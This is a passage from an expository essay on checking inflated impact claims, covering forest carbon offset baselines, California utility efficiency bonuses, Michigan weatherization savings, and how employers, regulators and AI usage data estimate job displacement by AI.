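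Adding the wet-forest correction to the others would raise the supported share to about 12%. The dry-forest correction could turn the African projects from near-failures into complete successes. However, their estimated average saving was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and dividing it by 0.11 magnifies the random error ninefold along with any real effect, so the African results are weak evidence for either side.

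Other critics argued that public maps miss clearing that developers' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues checked this in 36 project areas using a different public map, made for the European Union. It showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' figures. Counting only long-lasting clearing made the two figures roughly equal. This does not show that the map West and colleagues used is accurate, but studies based on the EU map also find heavy overclaiming.

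Mitchard and colleagues argue more convincingly that the comparison areas were poorly matched to the projects. One project in Congolese rainforest aimed to stop a logging concession from becoming active. Three of its four comparison areas were mainly savanna, and none was in a logging concession. At more than 80% of the sites, the land around the comparison forests was losing trees more slowly than the land around the project, which could make a successful project look ineffective.

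The fit test was also lenient. It allowed a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area. At ten sites, that was more than all the forest lost before the project began. Under the critics' stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed.

Verra adds that project boundaries distort the match. A project area must be fully forested at the start, so matching on its own history tends to select forests under little threat. West and colleagues had anticipated this, so they selected areas by how fast the surrounding forest was disappearing. When Mitchard and colleagues removed that filter, the result reversed at seven sites. One Colombian project went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its comparison forest to losing 2,500 hectares more. Removing a correction for a known bias should change the results, but swings this large make the estimate for a single project unreliable.

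Verra's broadest complaint is that no statistical comparison captures local pressures such as disputed land rights. If developers chose forests that faced unusual threats, comparison forests would understate what the projects saved. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the apparent over-crediting. They compared it with accessibility, the strongest influence they could measure.

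Before any adjustment, five of the 23 projects with usable claims had saved at least as much as they claimed. Adjusting for a hidden threat as influential as accessibility would raise that number to ten. Adjusting for one three times as influential would raise it to 17, leaving six that overclaimed, but nobody has identified a factor that strong. Local knowledge of such threats could therefore justify some projects' claims, but probably not the claims as a whole.

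### What other teams found

Verra also made the fair point that researchers have discretion too and could pick the comparison forests that give the answer they want. The best check is whether teams using other methods and maps get similar results.

Some studies have found larger effects than West and colleagues did. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and others, which found that 40 projects had cut deforestation by 47% relative to matched forest. The absolute reduction was small, from about 0.4% of the forest lost each year to 0.2%. Verra rated the 2022 study "moderately reliable".

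In the 17 projects with mapped reference regions, Swinfield and colleagues found that developers had claimed to save a median of 0.95% of the forest each year, while the independent estimate was 0.18%. Comparison forests lost 0.41% a year, so even if a typical project had stopped all clearing, it would have saved less than half of what it claimed.

| Study | Projects studied | Share of the claimed saving supported |
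|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 24 | 6%, or 10% after correcting the arithmetic |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 13% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 36, of which 23 had usable claims | 26% |

*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic control in 12 countries and is the source of the 13% figure, which Eos' *REDD Results and Realities* reports. The four rows are not independent, because Swinfield and colleagues pooled results from the other teams and some researchers worked on more than one study. Still, the estimates come from several methods and three satellite maps. It remains unclear whether developers overclaimed by a factor of four or of more than ten, but none of the estimates comes close to supporting their claims in full.

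In Swinfield and colleagues' synthesis, 36 of 44 projects had less deforestation than their comparison forests, although the difference was statistically significant for only 12. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru prevented more deforestation than they claimed.

A few large projects account for much of the excess. Developers claimed 10.7 times the real saving overall, but 4.0 times when the nine biggest issuers are excluded. This is partly a selection effect, since an inflated baseline generates more credits. A credit picked at random is therefore more likely to rest on an inflated baseline than a project picked at random.

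### California's regional averages

One remedy is to have a regulator set the baseline. California's carbon market comes close to this for forests in the United States. Polluters in California can meet part of their legal obligations by buying credits from landowners who promise to store more carbon in their forests, for example by delaying a harvest.

Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, studied the credits that landowners receive at the start of a project. These equal the carbon in the forest today minus a baseline, which is the average carbon over the next 100 years in a scenario without credits. Landowners write the scenario themselves, but the baseline cannot fall below "common practice", the average carbon per acre in similar forests across the region. The regulator calculates that average from government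 survey plots. Among the projects analysed, 89% had a baseline within 5% of this floor, so the regulator's number largely determined how many credits landowners received.

Landowners still chose which land to enrol. The region with the most projects, the Southern Cascades, runs from wet forests near the Pacific to much drier ones inland. Mixed conifer forest in the wettest part holds an average of 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but the regional average is 121.8. An average acre in the wettest part, where projects cluster, could therefore earn nearly 29 credits without any change in management.

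In New Mexico, one project was compared with an average that fit its forest badly. The rules allowed its owners to enrol a forest of mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the common-practice average was zero tonnes per acre. The project earned 4.4 million upfront credits. Its forest held less carbon than the average for survey plots with the same kinds of tree, and Badgley and colleagues concluded that it should have received no upfront credits.

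They repeated this comparison for 65 projects and found 30.0 million excess credits, or 29.4% of the total, worth about $410 million. A few projects had received too few credits. The calculation only replaces the regulator's broad average with a better-matched one, so it avoids the usual argument about unobservable counterfactuals. It doesn't account for landowners who would never have logged down to any average, so it covers only part of the possible overcrediting.

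This could happen without any misreporting. Landowners with unusually carbon-rich forests gained most from joining, so the regulator's average could be accurate for the region but wrong for the forests enrolled. Developers no longer set the baseline, but they could still profit by choosing which land to enroll.

### One baseline for a whole jurisdiction

Verra's newer method, VM0048, has outside data providers set the baseline and tries to account for differences between plots. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) explains that the providers first use past losses to predict total deforestation across a jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state. They then map the risk to each area, using factors such as distance to roads and rivers, and give each project its share of the total. Developers no longer choose a reference region, and their combined baselines cannot exceed the predicted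 loss for the jurisdiction. Baselines last six years instead of ten.

This should reduce the problem California had, since a remote forest gets a lower baseline than one beside a road. But the maps often ignore how people use the land. A well-guarded reserve on a farming frontier can look as threatened as the unprotected forest next to it, so its owner could still profit from enrolling it. Developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and measure deforestation inside their own projects.

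A preliminary analysis by Calyx Global found that 15 established Brazilian projects could issue about 40% fewer credits on average than under their old baselines. Almost half could lose 50% or more, and a few could gain slightly. The correction is substantial but may not be enough, since a project that had claimed four times its real saving would still claim 2.4 times that saving after a 40% cut. The Brazilian projects may have overstated their savings by less than that, however, and Calyx Global found that the new maps agreed closely with its own risk assessments.

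These credit volumes are forecasts, because no project had received credits under the method when the firm published them in April 2026. Verra had released the method two and a half years earlier. All 97 existing projects of this type must eventually switch to it, but some developers requested verification early enough to use their old baselines for another round. Only three of the five Peruvian projects then seeking verification were going to use the new maps, and probably none of the four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia would.

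The Integrity Council (ICVCM), which awards the market's main quality label, has approved the method only for unplanned deforestation, in its *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025). Projects that stop a planned conversion of forest, for instance to farmland, don't qualify.

The new baselines are still predictions, and Swinfield and colleagues warn that selection bias could return at the level of jurisdictions, because governments might be keener to enrol one when they expect deforestation there to fall anyway. They propose instead to issue credits only after comparing a project with similar unprotected forest over the same years. This need not delay payment, because developers already have to wait for measurements of their own forest. But developers could not know in advance how many credits a successful project would earn, which makes it harder to finance. West and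 colleagues also point out that someone could deliberately damage the comparison forest to make a project look better.

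## Energy utilities: savings claims that a regulator checked and paid for

An electricity meter is far more accurate than a satellite map of forest loss, but it records only how much electricity a household used. A utility that claims to have saved energy still has to estimate how much the household would have used otherwise.

Many utilities subsidise efficient light bulbs, appliances or insulation. Companies that sell energy have little reason to do this unless a regulator rewards them. California's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), explained in *Resolution E-5007* (2019) that utilities might otherwise invest in power supplies, on which they earn a return. Customers fund the programmes through their bills, so they lose money if the utility collects a reward for savings that would have happened anyway.

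### Free riders

Some customers who take a rebate would have bought the efficient product without it. Evaluators call them free riders, and they pose the same problem as carbon projects that fail an additionality test. The net-to-gross ratio is the share of a programme's savings that remains after evaluators subtract the free riders' savings. A programme with gross savings of 100 units and a ratio of 0.6 gets credit for 60.

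In the simplest case, the calculation is:

net savings = products installed × energy saved per product × net-to-gross ratio

As with cookstoves, modest errors in each factor multiply. Suppose a utility claims that customers installed 1,000 bulbs, that each saves 50 kilowatt-hours a year, and that the ratio is 0.8, for a total saving of 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If customers installed only 800 bulbs, each saves 40 kilowatt-hours, and the ratio is 0.5, the real saving is 16,000 kilowatt-hours, or 40% of the claim.

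Evaluators can count bulbs and meter their use, but the ratio is much harder to measure. They sometimes estimate it with a control group. When every shopper can get the discount, there is no obvious control group, so evaluators often ask participants how likely they would have been to buy the same product without the discount. If the average answer is a 40% chance, the ratio is 0.6.

Buyers' answers about what they would have done without a rebate can be wrong in either direction. People who see themselves as careful with energy may say they would have bought the product anyway, which makes the programme look less effective. Others may credit the rebate because they are grateful for it or want it to continue. Some would have bought the same product a year later, which a yes-or-no answer misses. When the utility pays the discount to the manufacturer, shoppers may not know they received one.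 Surveys that ask AI users how much time they save depend on a similar guess. Asking more people makes the average more precise but does not remove a bias they share.

### California's bonus scheme

In 2007 the California Public Utilities Commission adopted a bonus scheme for the state's four large investor-owned utilities. The bonus depended on how much of the commission's savings goals they met, and was a share of the net benefits of their energy-saving programmes. Net benefits are roughly the cost of supplying the energy that customers no longer needed, minus the cost of the programmes.

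| Savings as a share of the goal | Result for the utility |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 12% of net benefits |
| 85% to 100% | 9% of net benefits |
| 65% to 85% | Nothing |
| Below 65% | A penalty |

Because of the thresholds, a small difference in measurement could have a large effect on what the utilities earned. The commission expected them to earn about $175 million in total if they all just reached 85% of their goals, but they would have earned nothing at 84%.

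The commission had some protection against inflated claims. In 2005 it had moved responsibility for evaluations from the utilities to its own Energy Division, which hired outside contractors. It also planned to pay the utilities in instalments and hold back 30% of each, later raised to 35%, until the final evaluation.

The evaluators' first report was late, so the commission based the first instalment on the utilities' own figures and held back 65%. For the second instalment, it used the evaluators' estimate of net benefits, but it relied on the utilities' original assumptions to decide whether they had met their goals. The consumer group TURN objected to this mix of figures and assumptions in its *Application for Rehearing* (2010). By then the utilities had received $143.7 million, which they would not have to return under the scheme's normal rules.

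### What the evaluators found

The full evaluation of the 2006 to 2008 programmes had a budget of $97 million and was one of the largest of its kind in the world. The contractors checked net-to-gross ratios for programmes behind 90% of the claimed electricity savings, and energy saved per product for 86%. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding the Risk/Reward Incentive Mechanism Earnings True-Up for 2006-2008* (2010) reports that the utilities claimed energy savings equal to 151% of the goals, while the evaluators found 62%. For reductions in peak demand, the figures were 122% and 55%.

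The evaluators confirmed only about two-fifths of the energy savings the utilities claimed. Much of the difference came from ordinary screw-in light bulbs, which made up a large part of the programmes. The utilities had overestimated how many of the bulbs were in use and how much energy each one saved, and had underestimated how many buyers were free riders, who would have bought the bulbs anyway.

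The Energy Division also calculated the total bonus under different assumptions:

| Figures used | Total bonus for 2006 to 2008 |
|---|---|
| The utilities' reported savings | About $400 million |
| The same, corrected for the number of products installed | About $300 million |
| Evaluated installations and energy savings, without the evaluators' net-to-gross ratios | About $200 million |
| Evaluated savings, including those ratios | About $29 million, or minus $45 million after a penalty for one utility |

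The net-to-gross ratio, the hardest part to verify, changed the total by about $170 million, not counting a penalty for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). PG&E would have owed $74 million because, by the evaluators' figures, it narrowly missed 65% of its peak-demand goal.

Kaufman and Palmer (2010), in *Energy-Efficiency Program Evaluations*, compared utility and third-party estimates for California programmes and found that the utilities' estimates were systematically higher. They concluded that outside evaluation was a useful check on utilities' incentive to overstate savings, but found that the result depended on who did the evaluation. Outside estimates are therefore uncertain too, which matters when a small change in the estimate can turn a bonus into a penalty.

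### The dispute over payment

The utilities complained about small samples, poor documentation and net-to-gross ratios based on participants' own reports. The Energy Division and its contractors answered about 1,700 comments and corrected some numbers. The commission's ratepayer advocates and TURN wanted it to use the evaluation because the Energy Division had no financial interest in the result. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sided with the utilities.

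The utilities had a stronger argument about timing. A study showing that more lighting customers were free riders came out in October 2007, with 14 months of the three-year programme left. PG&E had to commit its lighting subsidies at least 120 days before the products reached the market, and it could not have changed what it had already spent. The commission agreed that a bonus should depend on what a utility could reasonably have known at the time.

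That is a defensible way to reward managers, but it no longer measures what the programmes achieved. The utilities also had some warning, because when the commission approved the programmes in 2005, it noted that the assumed ratios might be too high and said it would correct them afterwards. It had also accepted that without this correction, utilities might exaggerate their assumptions when planning, but by 2010 it had decided that public review of the plans was enough protection against this.

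In December 2010 the commission awarded the utilities a total of $211.9 million, including instalments already paid. It mostly used the assumptions from 2005, corrected for the number of products installed. To compensate customers for the extra risk, it cut the utilities' share of net benefits to 7%, a figure it described as a judgment. It did not decide whether the evaluators were right. Commissioners Dian Grueneich and Nancy Ryan wrote dissents. According to the Manteca Bulletin, the ratepayer advocates said the commission's own evaluation showed that the utilities deserved no bonuses.

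Using the old assumptions would have penalised Southern California Edison, the only one of the four utilities that had tried to correct them. Edison had updated some of its figures during the programme, which lowered its claimed savings. It pointed out that the other three would now earn more for having changed nothing. The commission recalculated Edison's bonus using Edison's original assumptions, which left the utility no worse off for having updated its figures but meant that its bonus no longer reflected the corrections.

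State energy planners later used the evaluators' lower estimates to decide how much electricity California needed. In an email, Tagnipes, a member of the CPUC's staff, quoted a 2011 state energy report that called those estimates the most thorough to date. The commission had argued that planning power supplies around exaggerated savings would make no sense. But the state used a much higher estimate to decide what it owed the utilities.

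In 2015 the commission agreed to reconsider the awards. The ratepayer advocates and TURN argued that PG&E should return all of its roughly $104 million. PG&E agreed to return $29.1 million, under a settlement that the commission approved in its *Decision Adopting Settlement Agreement* (2016). Under a separate settlement, Edison agreed to return $13.5 million of its $74.4 million. The other two utilities agreed to return $3.7 million each. The four utilities kept about $161.8 million. The settlements avoided a full hearing on whose estimates were correct.

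### Projected and measured savings in Michigan

Even without free riders, a programme can save much less energy than its designers expect. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested this in Michigan with the Weatherization Assistance Program, a federal programme that gives low-income households free insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces. An auditor visits each home and enters its details into a computer model, which estimates how much energy each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements whose projected savings at least cover their cost.

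The researchers could not deny eligible households a public benefit, so they randomly chose which ones to encourage to apply. About a quarter of the 34,161 households received visits, calls and help with the paperwork, while the rest could still apply on their own. The researchers matched 28,888 of the households with monthly gas and electricity records.

Persuading people to accept about $5,000 of free work proved surprisingly difficult. After almost 7,000 initial home visits, participation reached about 6% in the encouraged group, compared with 1% in the control group. Encouragement therefore changed the outcome for only about one household in twenty, and the researchers had to scale up the average difference between the groups to find the effect on those homes:

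effect per weatherized home = difference in average energy use ÷ difference in participation

For example, if the encouraged group used 1% less energy on average, the saving per additional weatherized home would be 1% ÷ 0.05, or 20%. This assumes that encouragement affected energy use only by getting homes weatherized. The researchers found no change in energy use among encouraged households that did not take part, which supports the assumption.

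Weatherization cut energy use by an estimated 20%. That saved only 17 million British thermal units a year, compared with the 56 million that the model had projected. The energy saved over the life of the improvements was worth about $2,350, while the work cost $4,585.

One possible explanation was that people kept their homes warmer once heating became cheaper. To test this, surveyors recorded thermostat settings in 899 homes and measured the air temperature in 688. Weatherized homes were 0.65°F warmer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their thermostats were set slightly lower. The winters were also colder than average, which should have increased the savings.

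The most likely explanation is that the model was wrong. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The optimizer's curse may have widened the gap, because an improvement was more likely to pass the cost test if the model overestimated its savings.

Savings can be overstated without any intent to mislead. Nonprofit agencies and similar local groups provided the improvements for free and had no shareholders who would profit from inflated savings, although they did have federal stimulus money to spend before a deadline. Fowlie and colleagues also cite a study of a Wisconsin programme open to better-off households, where measured gas savings were 29% of what the engineering model predicted.

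The trial covered one state, and its results mainly describe households that needed persuading. In a separate comparison of households that had applied for the programme, the researchers found savings of only 8% to 10%. They suspected that errors in the records had made this estimate too low, but using it in place of the trial's estimate would make the model's projections look even worse.

### Why better data did not end the argument

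California's regulator had several advantages that carbon markets lacked. Utilities had years of customer meter readings, while a carbon project might have only an occasional survey. The Energy Division chose the evaluators, whereas carbon developers hired their own auditors. The commission also controlled the bonus and could recover money it had already awarded by reducing future payments.

These advantages exposed the overstatement but did not settle how much to pay. Meter readings cannot identify free riders, and more than $100 million depended on the estimate of how many there were. The results also arrived after the utilities had spent the money. The commission was reluctant to punish the utilities because it wanted them to treat efficiency as a core part of their business. A regulator that depends on a company's cooperation may find it hard to use its power.

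The CPUC replaced the scheme in 2013. Under the new one, it published a list each year, in advance, of products whose estimated savings might be wrong by 50% or more. Evaluators later measured the savings from those products, and the commission used agreed estimates for the rest. Utilities therefore knew in advance which estimates might change, and evaluation money was reserved for the products that most needed measuring.

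The new scheme also paid utilities for preparing their estimates well, based on the quality of their submissions, their internal checks and their cooperation with reviewers. In the awards the CPUC approved in 2019, these payments made up almost a third of the total before refunds from the old scheme. They gave utilities a reason to be careful that did not depend on claiming large savings.

The checks still had problems. Contracting delays left the staff without the resources to evaluate the 2016 programmes, so they applied 2015 results to similar products. One utility then found exceptionally large errors in the staff's report. But much less money was at stake than before. The 2019 awards, which covered 2016 and part of 2017, came to about $30 million before refunds.

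### Measuring savings at the meter

According to a 2012 survey cited by Fowlie and colleagues, regulators in 81% of US states with significant efficiency programmes used engineering estimates made in advance. By 2020, nearly all state commissions used evaluation results for general oversight, according to *Energy program evaluation across US* (2020) from ACEEE, a research group that promotes energy efficiency. This does not necessarily mean that payment depended on the results.

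One alternative is to pay for metered savings. California's Public Utilities Code required the commission to authorise new incentives for existing buildings by September 2016, and recognised the need to include "meter-based performance" in savings goals and budgets. Paying for metered savings avoids the Michigan problem because a household's own bills replace a modelled estimate of its energy use before the work.

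The evaluator still has to adjust for the weather. Gas use rises roughly in a straight line with heating degree days, a measure of how cold a period was and for how long. Suppose a home's past bills show that it uses 20 units of gas a month plus 0.08 for each degree day. In a month with 1,000 degree days, it used 100 units. A year later, after new insulation, the same month is milder, with 750 degree days. Without the insulation, the home would be expected to use 80 units. It uses 70, so the saving is 10. Comparing the two bills directly would give a saving of 30.

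Other changes are harder to adjust for. A new baby or a lost job can keep people at home and raise their heating bill, and a recession can lower bills across a city. Comparing participants with similar households over the same months can remove the effect of the recession, and averaging over many homes reduces the effect of individual changes. But the meter shows the same drop whether or not the customer would have insulated the house without a rebate. To exclude the savings of free riders, the evaluator needs a comparison group that includes people who would have bought the insulation on their own, as the control group in Michigan did.

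## Employers and AI companies estimating job displacement

A utility had to estimate its savings to earn its bonus, and evaluators could then dispute the estimate. Employers that lay people off usually give a reason, but they rarely say how many of those jobs they would have kept without AI. If the reason is AI, they are claiming displacement, meaning that the jobs disappeared because a system now does the work.

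### New York's layoff form

In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced that employers would have to disclose when a mass layoff was related to AI. The state's labor commissioner, Roberta Reardon, wanted data "coming from the employer, not just somebody making it up", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025). She acknowledged that defining an AI-related layoff would be hard.

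New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to the form for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* explains that employers who tick the box then specify AI or another technology on a second screen.

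Almost a year later, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. No employer gave AI as a reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still found no such notice in May 2026. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated the first-year figure of zero in December.

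Employers across the United States attributed about 4.7% of the job cuts announced in the first eleven months of 2025 to AI. At that rate, employers would have attributed around 1,300 of the job losses in New York's notices to AI. A few large employers can account for many of the cuts attributed to AI, so New York might have had fewer by chance, but a count of zero is low enough to need an explanation.

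New York's WARN form may miss many cases. The state changed the form without changing the law behind it, and National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether their software counts as "automation", or whether AI must be the only cause of the layoffs. Lawyers disagree about how binding the question is. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory.

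Employers don't have to report smaller layoffs on the form. A layoff generally counts if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 employees. A company with 3,000 people in one office could therefore lay off 240 of them in a month without filing a mass-layoff notice. In July 2026 a nurses' union said that a Bronx hospital had replaced 12 nurses with AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). Even if the union is right, 12 is too few to require a notice.

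The labor department has ways to check. One employment lawyer told Bloomberg Law that it often asks employers for more information and sometimes audits them, and another suggested that it could interview the people who lost their jobs. Interviews could establish that a company had introduced a chatbot, but they would be less useful for establishing whether it would have kept the workers without one.

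In August 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey how AI had affected their workforces. Very few reported layoffs, although some said they had scaled back hiring. These answers were similar to those on layoff notices, even though firms have much less reason to mislead a survey of this kind than to avoid an awkward answer on a notice. This suggests that employers were not simply hiding a large number of AI layoffs. The survey came before most of the period in which employers began to blame AI much more often, so it provides little evidence about layoffs in 2026.

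### Different answers for different audiences

Employers can gain by telling investors that AI is the reason for layoffs. If a company cuts staff because sales are falling but credits AI, investors may conclude that it has found a cheaper way to work. Employees, customers and politicians are likely to take the same statement badly. In *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Onwards HR, which sells software for managing layoffs, quotes its chief executive on the "real reputational risk" of attributing a layoff to AI. An employer has little to gain by ticking the AI box on New York's form.

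In early 2024, UPS gave conflicting accounts of whether AI had contributed to its layoffs. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, for example by letting salespeople prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. Within days, a spokesperson said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected it to the layoffs. Fortune (2024) called this kind of manoeuvre an "AI two-step".

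The New York filings contain less clear-cut examples. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed notices without selecting automation, although all three had discussed adopting AI tools. Amazon's chief executive had also written in 2025 that he expected generative AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years", according to the NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. His forecast and Amazon's filing could both be true, because the form covers a particular layoff.

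The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan treats the zero count on New York's layoff form as one sign of "AI-washing", in which companies credit AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. He argues that companies are more careful when a statement has legal consequences. This is plausible, but the consequences of leaving the box empty are unclear, and an employer that wanted to avoid attention would also leave it empty. The zero is therefore consistent with companies either exaggerating AI's role in public or concealing it on the form.

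Some companies attribute job cuts to AI in formal documents. Oracle wrote in its annual report that deploying AI had reduced its workforce and might reduce it further, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. A company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in such a report, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark on an earnings call. But Oracle let go of around 21,000 people in a year, and the statement doesn't include how many of them AI displaced.

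School districts could correct an education developer's claim by dividing it by the typical exaggeration. That correction doesn't work for employers' statements about AI, because whether employers are likely to overstate or understate its effect depends on their audience.

### The monthly count of AI layoffs

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers hire to help departing staff find new work. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and groups them by the reason given. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 54,836 of the cuts announced in 2025 to AI. Giella reports that the 2026 figure had reached 142,393 by the end of November, or 21% of all cuts announced that year.

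Total cuts over the same period, the first eleven months of 2026, fell 41% from a year earlier to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*), partly because the federal government's mass layoffs of 2025 had ended. Excluding the 293,753 cuts attributed to the government's cost-cutting drive, the total still fell by about a fifth. The report's counts would look the same whether AI displaced many more people while other causes of layoffs faded, or employers started to give AI as the reason for cuts they would previously have called restructuring.

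The monthly figures are also extremely uneven:

| Month | Announced cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 142 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |

*November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (Trading Economics, 2026) gives the March figure, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, a Chinese financial site, 2026) gives those for October and November. A few large announcements can easily dominate a month's total, so the sixteenfold rise in layoffs attributed to AI between October and November does not reflect an equal rise in AI's ability to replace workers.

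In November, Procter & Gamble, an Ohio maker of household products, said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly by automating. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 job cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio had more cuts than any other state. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably made up much of the November figure, although most of those jobs may not disappear for years. The company cannot yet know how many people it would have employed in 2030 without the technology.

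Even if all 142,393 cuts were real displacement, they would amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs. The count could still miss most of AI's effect, since employers don't announce the vacancies they decide not to fill.

### Why an honest employer may not know

Suppose a call centre employs 100 people. It loses a contract that supplied a fifth of its work and installs software that lets it handle the remaining calls with a fifth fewer people. It now needs 64 employees. If it had lost the contract but not installed the software, it would have needed 80, so the counterfactual impact of the software is 16 jobs.

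The lost contract also accounts for 16 jobs by the same method, because the centre would have needed 80 people if it had kept the contract and installed the software. The two figures add up to 32, but 36 people have left. The other four jobs would have disappeared if either change had happened alone, so avoiding just one of the changes would not have saved them. An employer could honestly attribute 16 or 20 of the layoffs to AI, depending on whether it considers the contract or the software first. It could also honestly give "economic circumstances" as the main reason on a form with one checkbox.

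Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Bloomberg Law that it is hard to blame AI for any particular job loss when market conditions or something else could explain it. The problem gets harder when a company reorganises gradually. A manager might leave two posts empty in the spring, merge two teams in the summer and lay off five people in the winter. AI could have influenced each decision without being the stated reason for any of them.

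An employer can also lose jobs to an AI system it doesn't use. A translation agency might shrink because its clients have switched to chatbots. The agency would report a lost contract, and the clients would have no layoffs to report. Both would be answering truthfully, but neither would report the displacement. New York's employers did give reasons such as terminated contracts and economic conditions.

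AI can also lead to layoffs without any AI system displacing workers. A company may cut a department to pay for chips and data centres, and nobody does that department's work any more. Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments* describes layoffs at Amazon alongside increased spending on AI. An employer that says it cut jobs "because of AI" could mean that it needed the money for AI or that AI took over the work.

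### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

Economists can estimate displacement without asking employers for a reason. They use payroll records to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with occupations in which it can do little. The less exposed occupations provide the baseline:

relative change = (exposed jobs after ÷ exposed jobs before) ÷ (less exposed jobs after ÷ less exposed jobs before) − 1

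Suppose jobs exposed to AI fall from 1,000 to 900 while less exposed jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,050. Exposed jobs have then fallen by about 14% relative to less exposed jobs (0.90 ÷ 1.05 − 1). This comparison reflects vacancies that employers never filled, which a count of layoffs misses.

The comparison does not directly measure job losses across the whole economy. In the example, the baseline implies that there would have been 1,050 exposed jobs without AI, so 150 have been lost. But the 50 extra jobs in the less exposed occupations may exist only because displaced workers moved there and employers found work for them. In that case, the economy has lost 50 jobs, a third of the apparent loss.

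The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After companies widely adopted generative AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to it, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

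The researchers compared jobs within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a fall in sales. The comparison does not rule out causes that mainly affect young people in exposed jobs. For instance, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have stopped recruiting graduates when interest rates rose. But the result held when the researchers left out technology firms, so a hiring slowdown at those firms cannot easily account for all of it.

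In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also from 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found that workers who used chatbots had much the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not. This can partly be reconciled with the American evidence, because an average over all workers can hide a loss among the youngest, and someone who was never hired cannot appear as a chatbot user at work. Danish employers may also have reacted differently from American ones.

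Both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. More recent work has found broadly similar results, according to CFi.CN. Several studies find no mass unemployment so far, but larger effects on people early in their careers and relatively more layoffs at big companies that have adopted AI.

National statistics don't show how many jobs AI has displaced. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that inflation had risen to 3.8% in October, and high costs could also make employers cautious about hiring. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect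 of AI from the effect of high costs.

### What an AI company can learn from its users

Companies that sell AI have records of what their customers use it for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an analysis of such records called the Economic Index. Anthropic samples conversations, uses a classifier to match them with tasks, and identifies which occupations normally involve those tasks. From this it calculates "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude.

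Outside researchers would find it very hard to measure which tasks people actually use AI for. The usual alternative is theoretical exposure, the share of tasks that a language model could do in principle, but people may never use one for many of those tasks. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used an earlier edition of Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those in which it mostly assists them. The fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in the first group.

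But usage alone cannot show how many jobs AI has displaced. Suppose Claude takes over 40% of the work in an occupation. Each worker can then handle about 1.67 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.6). If demand for the product stays the same, employers need 40% fewer people, but if it rises by two-thirds, they need as many as before. Observed exposure would be 40% in both cases.

The number of conversations has the same weakness. Ten editors who each use Claude ten times a week produce 100 conversations a week. If their employer lays off five and the other five use Claude twice as often, the total is still 100. Anthropic would need the employer's payroll to detect the layoffs.

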